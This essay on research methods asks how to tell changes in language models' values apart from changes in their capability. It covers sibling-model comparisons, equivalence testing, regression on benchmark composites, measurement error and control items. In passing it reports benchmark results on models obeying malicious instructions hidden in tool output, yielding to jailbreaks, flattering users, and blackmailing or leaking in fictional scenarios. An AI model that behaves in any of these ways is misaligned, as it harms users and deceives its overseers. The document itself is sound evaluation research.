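Models of the same size can differ in skill because of their post-training. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested knowledge of real-world statistics on 94 tasks, and in every model family the post-trained model did at least as well as its base model. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), the better version depended on the task. Qwen3 base models were slightly better than their instruction-trained versions at choosing between "a" and "an", but clearly worse at choosing between "is" and "are" in a task that involved arithmetic, so no single score could show which version was more capable.

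Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, built a broader check from 28 existing benchmarks. They sorted the measures into three groups:

| Group | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| CAN | What the model can do when prompted well | Knowledge, reasoning, robustness to rephrasing and to other languages |
| WILL | What the model does by default | Refusing, length of answers, hedging |
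| HOW | How reliably it carries out instructions | Keeping to an output format, using tools, consistency over several turns |

They then gave seven instruction-trained models further training on legal or medical data. After legal training, one Qwen3 model with 80 billion parameters barely changed on the usual benchmarks, gaining 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 0.7% on a test of instruction following. But its performance across languages fell by 16.4%. A researcher who matched models on MMLU-Pro alone would have missed this drop, and could have mistaken it for a change of opinion when surveying the models' values in several languages.

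Researchers studying values should match models on the CAN and HOW measures but not on WILL. Matching on a tendency to refuse or hedge could remove part of the change they are looking for, although they still need to count refusals separately.

*CapTrack* also gives a reason for caution about *Value Drifts*. Under matched training conditions, its measures fell by 12.7% on average after training on demonstrations and by 2.7% after DPO. Thede and colleagues started from models that already followed instructions, so these figures do not carry over directly to base models. But if the pattern holds there, training on demonstrations, the stage that moved stances most in *Value Drifts*, is also the stage most likely to change capability. Bhatia and colleagues ran four standard benchmarks, including MMLU, and report no decline, but they give no scores, and a gain in capability would also complicate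 the comparison.

### Can a base model answer the questions at all?

A base model has not learned to answer questions, so its replies may reveal little about its preferences. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trains chosen opinions into models in varying amounts. Before that training, the base model Qwen3 8B selected the same answer option on 95% to 100% of the questions. If a letter or position bias makes a base model answer this way, almost any change in its answers after post-training could just mean that it has started responding to the content of the options.

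Accommodating the base model's limits can also distort measurements of the chat model. Chat models are trained to use a conversation format with markers around each turn, which base models have never learned. To treat both alike, Reblitz-Richardson gave Ai2's OLMo 3 models each scenario as plain text and measured the probability of each option letter. A scenario counted only if the letters together received at least half of the probability. The base model did so on 359 of 397 scenarios and the finished chat model on only 242, so the plain format worked less well for the chat model in this study.

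The prompt format also changed the result. On the same 310 scenarios, with no pressure to break a rule, the model fresh from training on demonstrations leaned 0.019 away from the rule-breaking option when acting, compared with its own judgement, if prompted in plain text. In its own chat format, it leaned 0.033 towards that option. The base model, which only works with plain text, leaned 0.024 towards it. A researcher who compared the two models in plain text would have wrongly concluded that post-training made the model more cautious, because the apparent caution came from the format.

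Reblitz-Richardson therefore relied on comparisons between later stages of training, all in the chat format. In that format, the lean towards the rule-breaking option grew by 0.011 during DPO. *Value Drifts* has a similar problem because its base models needed the word "Response:" after each question to prompt an answer, so part of the early drift may come from learning to answer at all. The difference between the trained WildChat and Alpaca siblings is safer evidence because both had learned to answer.

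### Testing for equality with a margin

A small test can miss even a large difference in capability, so two models aren't necessarily equally capable just because their benchmark scores show no statistically significant difference, though researchers often treat them as if they were. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which examines claims that compressed models perform as well as the originals, recommends equivalence testing instead. Researchers first set an equivalence margin, the largest difference that will still count as no difference. They then run two one-sided tests, one to reject the possibility that the first model is better by at least the margin, and one to reject the possibility that the second is. At the usual 5% level, both tests succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin.

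Suppose one sibling answers 71% of a test correctly and the other 70%, and the researchers have set a margin of 3 percentage points. If each model answers its own random sample of $n$ questions, the standard error of the difference is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.71 \times 0.29}{n} + \frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{n}},$$

and the 90% interval is 1 point plus or minus $1.645 \times SE$. The conclusion depends on the number of questions:

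| Questions per model | 90% interval, in points | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | −4.3 to 6.3 | No | Not shown |
| 4,000 | −0.7 to 2.7 | No | Yes |
| 40,000 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Yes | Yes |

The test finds no difference with 400 questions, but one sibling could still be 6 points better. With 40,000 questions, it detects a real difference that is too small to matter. For example, *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, reports that four models did detectably better in one language than in the other, by up to 4.8 points, but that their scores in the two languages were equivalent within the margin of 10 points.

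Showing equivalence in this example requires at least 2,800 questions per model. Researchers can reduce that number by giving both models the same questions and analysing the results in pairs. If exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of the questions, about 680 questions are enough.

The hardest part is choosing the margin. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) set it at 5 points because the groups of models it compared differed by 30 to 48 points, and repeated the test with margins of 3 and 7. Researchers have to choose the margin before they see the results, since otherwise they can pick one their data will pass. In *PRISM* (2026), a study of steering models that use software tools, all five comparisons passed with a margin of 7 points, but the paper calls the finding exploratory because a reviewer suggested that margin after the main results were in.

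For value comparisons, the guessing formula from the previous section suggests a way to set the margin. Suppose two models have the same underlying preference $p$, and each guesses as often on value questions as on a balanced two-option test with right answers. If their accuracies on that test differ by $\Delta a$, guessing makes their observed preferences differ by

$$\Delta P_{\text{obs}} = 2\left(p-\tfrac12\right)\Delta a.$$

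Since $p$ is at most 1, the difference in preferences from guessing can't exceed the difference in accuracy. If two sibling models are equivalent within 3 points on such a test and their stated preferences differ by 15, guessing explains at most 3 of the 15 points. The formula doesn't cover systematic misreading or different beliefs about consequences, which need their own tests and margins.

### What matched siblings can still differ in

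When sibling models pass these checks, neither size nor pretraining explains a difference between them, and the measured capabilities explain little of it. Post-training can still make them differ in how often they refuse, how readily they agree, or whether they behave differently when they recognise a test, without changing which outcomes they favour.

It can also be unclear which part of post-training caused a difference. In *Value Drifts*, the models trained on WildChat saw more than five times as many examples as those trained on Alpaca, so the amount of training differed as well as its content. The reversed labels avoid this problem because both versions of a model saw the same prompts and answers, and only which answer was preferred changed. Any skill gained just from seeing the text should be similar in both.

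Comparing siblings also cannot reveal the values that pretraining gave all of them. Bhatia and colleagues leave pretraining for later work, and their largest models have 8 billion parameters, so their results do not show what happens at the scale of the strongest systems. Developers often withhold the base models that outsiders would need to find out. Microsoft did not release one for Phi-4, and Binz and colleagues could not get larger base models for the latest Qwen generations. For many of the models people use, researchers can make only the weak comparison and have to adjust statistically for any remaining differences in capability.

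## What does regressing preferences on benchmark scores remove?

When researchers have no sibling models to compare, they can regress preferences on benchmark scores across many other models. This estimates what a model of a given capability usually prefers, and researchers can then check whether a new model departs from that estimate. The comparison removes the differences in preference that benchmark scores predict. The remaining differences may include a change in values, along with anything else not predicted by the scores.

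### The procedure

Researchers first give every model the same benchmarks and combine the scores into a capability composite, one number per model. The simplest way is to rescale each benchmark so that its scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the models, and then average them. They then fit a line:

$$P_i = a + b\,C_i + e_i.$$

Here $P_i$ is the strength of a preference in model $i$, $C_i$ is the model's composite, and the residual $e_i$ is the part of the preference that the line does not predict.

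In the first section's example, a new model picked an outcome 80% of the time. The old training would have produced 75% at the same capability, but nobody could observe that figure. A regression estimates it from other models. If models with a composite benchmark score of 0 pick the outcome 60% of the time, and the share rises by 10 percentage points for each unit of the score, then a model that scores 1.5, as the new model does, should pick it 75% of the time. The new model's residual is the difference between 80% and 75%, or 5 points. This estimate depends on the assumption that the other models show how a model with the old training would have behaved.

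It may seem enough to compare the average residuals of old and new models, but this understates the difference between them if the new models are also more capable. Suppose capability has no effect on a preference. Two old models, with composites of 0 and 1, pick an outcome 60% of the time, and two new ones, with composites of 1 and 2, pick it 70% of the time. The best-fitting line still rises by 5 points per unit, because the more capable models tend to be the new ones. The residuals average −2.5 for the old models and +2.5 for the new, so the 10-point gap looks like 5. Researchers avoid this by estimating both effects at once:

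$$P_i = a + b\,C_i + \theta N_i + e_i,$$

where $N_i$ is 1 for a new model and 0 for an old one. In the example, $\theta$ comes out at the correct 10 points.

The partial correlation does the same job for a variable such as release date. It is the correlation between preference and date after removing from both what capability predicts. If $r_{PD}$ is the ordinary correlation between preference and date, and $r_{PC}$ and $r_{DC}$ are their correlations with capability, then

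$$r_{PD\cdot C} = \frac{r_{PD}-r_{PC}\,r_{DC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{PC}^2)(1-r_{DC}^2)}}.$$

When preference and date are linked only through capability, $r_{PD}$ equals $r_{PC}\,r_{DC}$ and the result is zero.

### Safetywashing

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) used a composite capability score to test whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability. The title is the paper's term for presenting a capability gain as progress on safety.

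They began with 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and language, and computed the first principal component of the rescaled scores rather than their average. This component is the weighted sum of scores along which the models differ most. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so the sum serves as a measure of general capability. It captured 70.8% of the variation in scores among 26 chat models and 78.3% among 27 base models.

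They then calculated the Spearman correlation between this capability score and each safety benchmark across the models. A Spearman correlation compares rankings, and ranges from 1 when two measures put the models in the same order to −1 when the orders are opposite. The table gives some of the results for chat models, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer. The last column is the squared correlation, the share of the variation in the models' safety ranking that a regression on their capability ranking would remove.

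| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 | 68% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 | 66% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 0.79 | 62% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to defeat its safety training | −0.31 | 10% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 | 25% |
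| Sycophancy | Does not repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | 45% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 | 77% |

ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlate with general capability about as strongly as the capability benchmarks correlate with one another, which is 0.675 on average. Ren and colleagues conclude that about half of the safety benchmarks they tested largely track capability. They also suggest a possible distinction between benchmarks of moral knowledge, such as ETHICS, and benchmarks of propensities, such as MACHIAVELLI and Sycophancy. They count the correlations for MACHIAVELLI and Sycophancy as low because they were looking for scores that rise with capability. But a regression removes variation associated with capability whether the correlation is positive or negative, so adjusting for capability would remove nearly half of the variation in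 sycophancy.

Regressing preferences on benchmark scores can remove differences in values as well as differences in capability. More capable models may flatter users more because they are better at working out what a user wants to hear, or because their developers train them more heavily on human approval, which would give them a stronger tendency to flatter. Both explanations produce the same correlation, but under the second, the regression removes a real difference in that tendency. It also removes any change in values that greater capability caused, because it is meant to estimate the direct effect of training rather than the total effect.

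One of Ren and colleagues' own results shows that a measure can track capability almost perfectly and still contain something else. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probabilities a model gives and what turns out to be true. If $c$ is a model's confidence in its answer and $q_c$ is the share of answers given with that confidence that are correct, the score has two parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{E\big[(q_c-c)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{E\big[q_c(1-q_c)\big]}_{\text{refinement}}.$$

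Suppose two models are both right 80% of the time, but one always states 80% confidence and the other always states 100%. Refinement is 0.16 for both, while calibration error is 0 for the first and 0.04 for the second. Their Brier scores, which add the two, are 0.16 and 0.20, so the Brier score does rise with overconfidence. But accuracy varies so much across chat models that the Brier score on MMLU correlated with accuracy at 0.955, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated at only 0.20. A value measure that correlates with capability at 0.95 could likewise contain a real difference in values that appears only after researchers separate it from capability.

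### An audit of agent-safety benchmarks

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) made a similar adjustment in *Safety, or Just Capability?* for tests of AI agents, models that act through software tools. They tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. Their composite averages rescaled scores on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They measured both scores themselves under a single protocol because developers' published scores come from varying test conditions.

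Three of the safety benchmarks covered most of the models. In R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' actions and decides which were unsafe. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in tool output. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task, such as a multi-step crime, an agent completes. Wang and colleagues compared scores on these benchmarks with three outside measures: success on 40 retail customer-service tasks, avoidance of blackmail and leaking in fictional scenarios, and resistance to 50 forbidden requests in three jailbreak wordings.

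For each pair, they ranked the models on the safety score, the outside measure and the capability composite. They then regressed the first two rankings on the capability ranking and correlated the residuals, which gives a rank-based partial correlation.

| | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability composite, unadjusted | +0.60 | −0.44 | +0.08 |
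| R-Judge, adjusted (share of harmless records recognised) | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent, adjusted | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm, adjusted | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

The only significant adjusted result is the correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance. Both tests measure willingness to help with harm, which suggests that models have a propensity to do so that exam scores do not explain. However, the adjustment removed little because capability was almost unrelated to jailbreak resistance.

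AgentHarm also mixes ability with willingness, since an agent that attempts a harmful task and fails counts as safe. This may partly explain why Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest models on GPQA, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models that completed all three benchmarks. When Wang and colleagues used the rate of outright refusals instead of the AgentHarm score, the correlation fell only to 0.67, so incompetence is unlikely to explain most of the correlation. Two models with no AgentHarm score create more uncertainty. If both had scored 0.90, the correlation would drop to 0.46, and its interval, −0.22 to 0.90, would include zero.

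How much a regression removes can also depend on how researchers score the same answers. On R-Judge, the share of harmless records that a model recognised as harmless had a correlation of 0.16 with MMLU, while balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on harmless and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71.

### Few models, many of them related

Language models are expensive to build, so these studies have far fewer observations than surveys of people. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between R-Judge and AgentHarm, which would suggest that models better at judging harmless records were more willing to do harm. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. Neither figure is adjusted for capability. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, which is about as many as expected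 if the two scores were unrelated.

Small samples also make real correlations easy to miss. A study's minimum detectable effect is the smallest true correlation that would reach significance 80% of the time. With 18 models, it was about 0.62. A true correlation of 0.4, which would matter in practice, had only about a 35% chance of reaching significance. The lack of a significant correlation between safety scores and task success is therefore weak evidence that the two are unrelated.

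The trend that a regression subtracts can be just as uncertain. Among 21 models, the more capable ones were more likely to blackmail or leak, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safety. The correlation was +0.07 among 19 models added later, and −0.16 across all 40. Wang and colleagues cannot tell whether the relation weakened, because their interval for the change runs from −0.25 to +0.78. A researcher who had adjusted for capability using the first 21 models would have expected capable models to behave worse, and might have credited a capable new model with values it does not have.

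Models from one developer share training data and methods, which further reduces the effective sample size. If six developers each contribute three nearly identical models, the study has closer to 6 observations than 18. Wang and colleagues checked for this by leaving out one developer at a time, and the correlation of +0.02 ranged from −0.22 to +0.39. They also drew random samples of whole developers rather than single models, and the interval for the AgentHarm–jailbreak correlation of 0.72 ran from 0.17 to 0.97. The same caution applies to the correlations with MMLU in *Utility Engineering*, since those models came from only seven developers.

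Models from different developers also behave differently at similar capability. Among three models with composite scores near 0.8, OpenAI's o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaking 99% of the time, xAI's Grok 4.3 70% and DeepSeek-V3 19%. The regression is meant to reveal such differences, and these are much too large to be sampling error. They do not prove that the developers instilled different values, however, because a composite of exam scores may miss an ability that the scenarios require.

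Even the direction of the capability trend differed between developers. More capable models tended to avoid blackmail and leaking more often among OpenAI's eight models (a correlation of +0.59), but less often among Alibaba's five Qwen models (−0.90). A single line fitted to all the models averages such trends and describes neither developer's trend accurately.

When models guess less, their measured preferences can move in opposite directions. For example, one developer's models might choose x over y with probability 0.9 when they read the question, while another's choose y with the same probability, and both choose evenly when they guess. If the guessing rate falls from 60% to 10% between the old and new models, the share of answers favouring x rises from 66% to 86% in the first family and falls from 34% to 14% in the second. The average stays at 50%, so a regression across both families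 finds no trend and removes nothing, even though the fall in guessing caused both changes. Researchers can fit a separate slope for each developer, but only if each has released several comparable models.

### Skills that the composite misses or exaggerates

A regression can only remove the abilities the composite measures. MMLU and GPQA don't test planning or tool use, so Wang and colleagues describe all their adjusted results as conditional on these two exams. For a study of stated preferences, the relevant skills are reading the options correctly, foreseeing their consequences and keeping to the answer format. If new models have improved at these skills more than their exam scores suggest, the improvement ends up in the residual and looks like a change in values.

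Benchmark scores can also rise faster than the ability they are meant to measure. This is often blamed on contamination, in which test questions leak into a model's training data. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) describes a subtler cause. Developers may legitimately train a model on the type of task a benchmark uses, for instance by including questions and answers in pretraining, without showing it any test questions. They may also choose training data for its effect on benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a systematic way to do this, which ranks documents by their similarity to benchmark questions. Even the top-ranked documents were only moderately similar to the questions, so such a method can work without leaked answers.

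Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models trained before and after November 2023. For the same pretraining compute, the newer models scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same task data before testing it, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, and the difference was no longer significant.

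Two further experiments support the researchers' explanation. In the first, they fine-tuned copies of only the older models, which produced a gap of similar size between the fine-tuned copies and the untouched ones. In the second, they changed the format of the questions. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no advantage when the researchers measured which answer a model gave the highest probability as a continuation of the question, but a large gap appeared when they listed the same answers as lettered options. On MMLU, switching from lettered options to likely continuations made the gap disappear. The newer models were mostly better at answering multiple-choice questions and did not necessarily know more.

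Regressing preferences on benchmark scores can make an unchanged preference appear to change when a model's score rises without a matching rise in capability. Suppose a preference strengthens by half a point for each additional point on MMLU, and a new model has gained 7 points only by practising multiple-choice questions. The regression then predicts a preference 3.5 points too strong. If the model's preference has not moved, its residual will be −3.5, which looks like a weaker preference.

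Whether this is an error depends on how the researchers measured the preference. In a forced choice between A and B, practice with lettered options probably improves the answers too, so it helps if the composite reflects this practice. If the models answered in free text, as they did in *Value Drifts*, the composite corrects for a skill they did not use.

Fine-tuning all models on the same task data makes their benchmark scores more comparable, but it could also change their preferences. Researchers would do better to fine-tune a copy of each model for the benchmarks and ask the original the value questions. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) warns that, on reasoning tasks, different training sets can give the same base model substantially different scores, and proposes a reinforcement learning method that needs no training set.

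### Curved relations and gaps in capability

A straight line fits badly if a preference levels off as models improve. Suppose the share of answers favouring an outcome is 50%, 70%, 80% and 85% in models with composite scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and none of the differences are due to values. The best straight line predicts 54%, 65.5%, 77% and 88.5%. The most capable model falls 3.5 points below its prediction, so if it is also the newest, its preference will seem to have weakened. Using ranks fixes this example because both measures put the four models in the same order. But ranking loses the size of the differences, and it doesn't help if the preference first rises and then falls as capability increases.

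Benchmark scores can be curved too. Small models often perform no better than chance until they reach a certain scale, and only then improve. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore built a bend into their regression:

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log F - k) + \theta N + r.$$

Here, $A$ is accuracy, $F$ is the computation used in pretraining, $r$ is the accuracy that guessing would give, and $N$ marks newer models. Below the threshold $k$, more computation has no effect on the predicted score. On MMLU, the threshold for the older models was about $10^{22}$ operations. Training them on 64,000 task examples lowered it to about $6 \times 10^{20}$, so some models that had scored at chance had ability that the usual test did not detect. An MMLU-based composite would have rated all of those models as equally incapable.

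If every new model is more capable than every old one, no formula helps, because the regression has to extend the trend among the old models into a range of capability where none of them lie. A small error in the slope then becomes a large error in the prediction. If the old models have capability scores around 0 and the new ones around 3, a slope error of 2 points per unit shifts the apparent change in values by 6 points.

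Researchers can reduce this problem by including small new models alongside large old ones. For example, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3 8B performed about as well as the older Llama 2 70B, which had used a similar amount of pretraining computation. When they fine-tuned older models, they included only those pretrained with at least as much computation as the smallest newer model. Such restrictions shrink the sample and limit the conclusions to the range where old and new models overlap.

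### Measurement error

Even if the composite measures the right ability, the relation is linear and the two generations overlap, the adjustment can fail because benchmark scores contain random error. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. Across 120 simulated days, the two correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's rough ratings of how hot it felt reduced it only to 0.33, which could be mistaken for a direct link between ice cream and drowning. Because the ratings were an imperfect measure of temperature, controlling for them removed only part of its influence. Statisticians call the remainder residual confounding.

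Capability alone can make a stated preference correlate with release date. Suppose the preference correlates at 0.7 with models' true capability, release date correlates with true capability at 0.8, and preference and date have no other link. The correlation between preference and date is then 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and controlling for true capability would reduce it to zero.

Researchers only have benchmark scores, however. A measure's reliability is the share of its variation that reflects the thing being measured and not error. With a reliability of 0.7, both correlations with capability shrink by a factor of $\sqrt{0.7}$, to about 0.586 and 0.669. The partial correlation becomes

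$$\frac{0.56 - 0.586 \times 0.669}{\sqrt{(1-0.586^2)(1-0.669^2)}} \approx 0.28.$$

Newer models seem to hold the preference more strongly than their capability explains, even though capability explains all of it.

Collecting more models makes the mistake more likely, because a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. With 18 independent models, this false correlation of 0.28 would be statistically significant about one time in five. With 50 models it would be significant about half the time, and with 200 almost always. Westfall and Yarkoni found the same pattern across a wide range of simulated studies.

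A reliability of 0.7 is realistic for a single benchmark. Ren and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.675 between benchmarks, which would equal the reliability of each one if they all measured the same ability equally well and had independent errors. Wang and colleagues report higher reliabilities, 0.96 for MMLU and 0.97 for GPQA, but they compared one half of each test's questions with the other half. Their figures show that each test ranks models consistently, but not that it measures general capability.

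Combining several benchmarks helps because independent errors partly cancel. In the example, averaging four benchmarks of this quality raises the reliability to 0.90 and lowers the false correlation to 0.11. Averaging twelve lowers the false correlation to 0.04. Averaging does not remove errors that the benchmarks share, as when practice at multiple choice raises every multiple-choice score.

Westfall and Yarkoni recommend latent-variable models, which researchers can also apply to individual questions. Such a model treats capability as an unobserved quantity that causes the scores on several benchmarks. It estimates the error in each benchmark and relates the preference directly to the unobserved quantity. In a test on 604 people who had completed two personality questionnaires, ordinary regression often indicated that the two versions of a trait contributed separately to behaviour, even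 for three traits that theorists consider identical across the questionnaires. The latent-variable model almost never gave this result.

The drawback is the number of observations required. Westfall and Yarkoni simulated a case where the confounding variable has a strong influence and the true partial correlation is 0.3. To detect that correlation 80% of the time, researchers need about 80 observations if they measure the confounding variable perfectly, 180 if the measure's reliability is 0.8, and 1,200 if it is 0.4. Few studies of language models have close to 180 observations, especially once related models count for less than independent ones.

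Sensitivity analysis needs no extra models. Researchers assume different values for the reliability and see whether the conclusion survives. In the example, they would observe the three correlations 0.56, 0.586 and 0.669, and correct the last two for each assumed reliability:

| Assumed reliability of the benchmark | Corrected partial correlation |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (no correction) | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 |
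| 0.8 | 0.14 |
| 0.7 | 0.00 |
| 0.6 | −0.28 |

A researcher who knows only that the reliability lies between 0.6 and 0.9 does not know the direction of the change. A claim that values have shifted is more convincing if the estimated shift has the same sign at every plausible reliability.

These corrections also assume that the benchmark measures the intended ability. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?*, a critique of research on intelligence tests, recounts a dispute over this assumption. If a composite measures exam knowledge, but errors on value questions come from misreading, correcting the composite for random error only makes the adjustment for exam knowledge more accurate.

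## What can questions without value content rule out?

Researchers can use control items to measure more directly how often a model misreads a particular set of value questions, which a composite of exam scores cannot show. Control items have the same format as the value questions, but their answers do not depend on values. If a newer model does better on the control items than an older one, researchers can estimate how much of the difference on the value items comes from better reading.

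The simplest control items are factual or arithmetic comparisons. A researcher who asks a model which of two outcomes it prefers also asks which of two numbers is larger, using the same layout and one-letter reply. For questionnaires with an agreement scale, researchers add reverse-worded items, so that a model that agrees with everything contradicts itself. In studies of honesty, they separately establish what a model believes, so that they don't count a mistake as a lie.

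### Correcting for guessing

If a model answers a control item correctly whenever it reads the question, and otherwise guesses evenly, its accuracy $a$ is again $1-g/2$, so its guessing rate $g$ is $2(1-a)$. If the model guesses equally often on the value items, the researcher can put $g$ into the earlier guessing formula and solve for the underlying preference:

$$p = \frac{P_{\text{obs}} - g/2}{1-g}.$$

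The table applies this to two models that seem to differ in how much they favour an outcome x.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on control items | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Guessing rate | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Share of value answers favouring x | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Underlying preference for x | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The newer model picks x 12 points more often, but the underlying preference is almost the same, so these answers show no change in values.

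Subtracting the change on the control items from the change on the value items does not isolate the change in preference, because guessing pulls a strong preference towards 50% further than a weak one. When the guessing rate falls from 0.6 to 0.1, the observed share rises by 25 points if $p$ is 1, by 12.5 points if $p$ is 0.75, and not at all if $p$ is 0.5. Subtraction would give 12 − 25 = −13 points here and suggest that the preference had weakened.

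The correction also magnifies sampling error. For the older model, the formula divides by 0.4, which makes any error in the observed share two and a half times as large. With 500 control answers and 500 value answers from each model, the 95% interval for the change in $p$ extends about 13 percentage points either side of the estimate, so a substantial change in values could go unnoticed. With 5,000 answers of each kind, the interval shrinks to about 4 points either side.

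The correct answers must also be split evenly between A and B. Otherwise a change in the model's default guess can look like better reading, as it did when GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 classified prime numbers.

### When control items mislead

The correction assumes that a model guesses equally often on both kinds of item. Arithmetic comparisons are usually short, while outcomes can be long and unfamiliar, so this may be false. In the example, the older model's 60% is compatible with quite different preferences:

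| Older model's guessing rate on value items | Its underlying preference for x | Change to the newer model's 0.74 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.67 | Strengthened by 8 points |
| 0.60 | 0.75 | Almost none |
| 0.75 | 0.90 | Weakened by 16 points |

One remedy is to ask a factual question about the same two outcomes, such as which of them mentions money, so that the model has to read the same text in both tasks. Researchers can also check for impossible results. If the older model picked x 75% of the time but had only 70% accuracy on the controls, the formula would give a preference of 1.125. A probability can't exceed 1, so unless sampling error explains the excess, this would mean that the model guesses less often on the value items than on the controls.

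The correction also requires that the model know every control answer. Suppose the older model does not know one answer in five and guesses on those items even after reading them. A control accuracy of 70% then implies a guessing rate on the value items of 0.5, not 0.6, and an underlying preference of 0.70. The preference has strengthened by about 4 points, but the standard correction misses the change because it counts ignorance as poor reading.

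Easy facts avoid this problem but create a ceiling effect. If a model answers all 300 controls correctly, a researcher can be 95% confident that it guesses on fewer than 2% of such items. But another model with the same score may misread more of the complicated outcomes. If the controls are so hard that a model is only 52% accurate, the formula multiplies any error in the observed share by 25, which makes the result useless.

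Some apparent controls contain hidden value content. A model with no interest in money has no reason to choose receiving $100 over $50, even if it knows which sum is larger. Moral questions with a widely accepted answer are even riskier controls. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) describes an earlier collection, MoralChoice, with 687 scenarios on which annotators largely agreed and 680 on which they did not. If a researcher used the agreed scenarios as controls, a model that gave an unpopular answer may have understood the scenario perfectly but have different values. Correcting for that answer would then remove part of the value difference the researcher meant to isolate.

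Even perfect control questions only measure reading, guessing and format. In the earlier example about selling antibiotics without a prescription, both models could answer every control question correctly and still disagree about how likely drug resistance is.

Wording changes can also serve as controls. Tjuatja and colleagues tested models for five biases that people show in surveys, such as choosing options near the top of a list. They compared the effects of wording changes that bias people with the effects of the harmless typing errors and scrambled letters described earlier. A model with a human-like bias should respond only to the first kind of change. Llama 2 70B came closest to the human pattern, but the harmless changes also shifted its answers significantly in three of the five tests. Without these controls, researchers could have mistaken its general sensitivity to wording for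 human-like bias.

### Reverse-worded items

Personality questionnaires often measure one trait with statements worded in opposite directions. An anxious person should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool". A respondent who agrees with both has a response bias, a tendency to choose one end of the scale regardless of the content.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separate trait from bias with a simple model. Let $\theta$ be a respondent's trait, $b$ the response bias and $m$ the midpoint of the scale. The average answer is $\theta + b$ on forward-worded items and $2m - \theta + b$ on reverse-worded items. If $F$ and $R$ are these two averages, then

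$$\hat\theta = m + \frac{F-R}{2}, \qquad \hat b = \frac{F+R}{2} - m.$$

Suppose an older model averages 4.2 on forward-worded items and 3.8 on reverse-worded ones, on a five-point scale with a midpoint of 3, while a newer model averages 3.4 and 3.0. Both have a trait score of 3.2, but the bias toward agreement has fallen from 1.0 to 0.2. A researcher who used only forward-worded items would see a drop of 0.8 and could mistake it for a change in values.

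Meyer and colleagues gave 56 chat models a 300-question personality inventory that 20,993 people had also completed. Between 40% and 60% of the items for each trait were reverse-worded, and the researchers correlated respondents' averages on these items with their averages on the forward-worded ones. The correlation is negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait, because a high average on one set goes with a low average on the other, and positive if they differ mainly in response bias, because both averages rise together.

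Across the five traits, the correlations ran from −0.82 to −0.69 for people and from +0.61 to +0.81 for language models. Under the researchers' model, a correlation of $\rho$ means response bias accounts for a share $(1+\rho)/2$ of the differences between respondents. This share is 81% to 90% for language models and 9% to 16% for people. Five language models gave the same number to every question, but the correlations remained positive without them, at 0.55 to 0.74.

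These percentages describe only the variation between respondents, so a bias that every model had to the same degree would not count towards them. They show that when two models score differently on such a questionnaire, response bias usually accounts for most of the difference.

Greater capability reduced the bias but did not remove it. Among the 46 open models, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters, the larger ones were only slightly less biased, and no correlation with size was significant. The ten proprietary models did better, matching the median person on two traits but showing about twice the median person's bias on two others.

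The bias can also make a model's answers look more consistent than they are. Meyer and colleagues examined 29 scales and tasks, including measures of risk-taking. Where almost all items pointed the same way, the models' answers had a reliability (Cronbach's alpha) of 0.85 to 0.96, which would normally suggest a coherent trait. Where the items were balanced, reliability fell to about zero. Consistent answers to one-directional questions are therefore poor evidence of a stable value.

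The cause of the bias is unclear. A general habit of agreeing does not explain it, since some models leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that five models leaned towards "no" in English, whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing.

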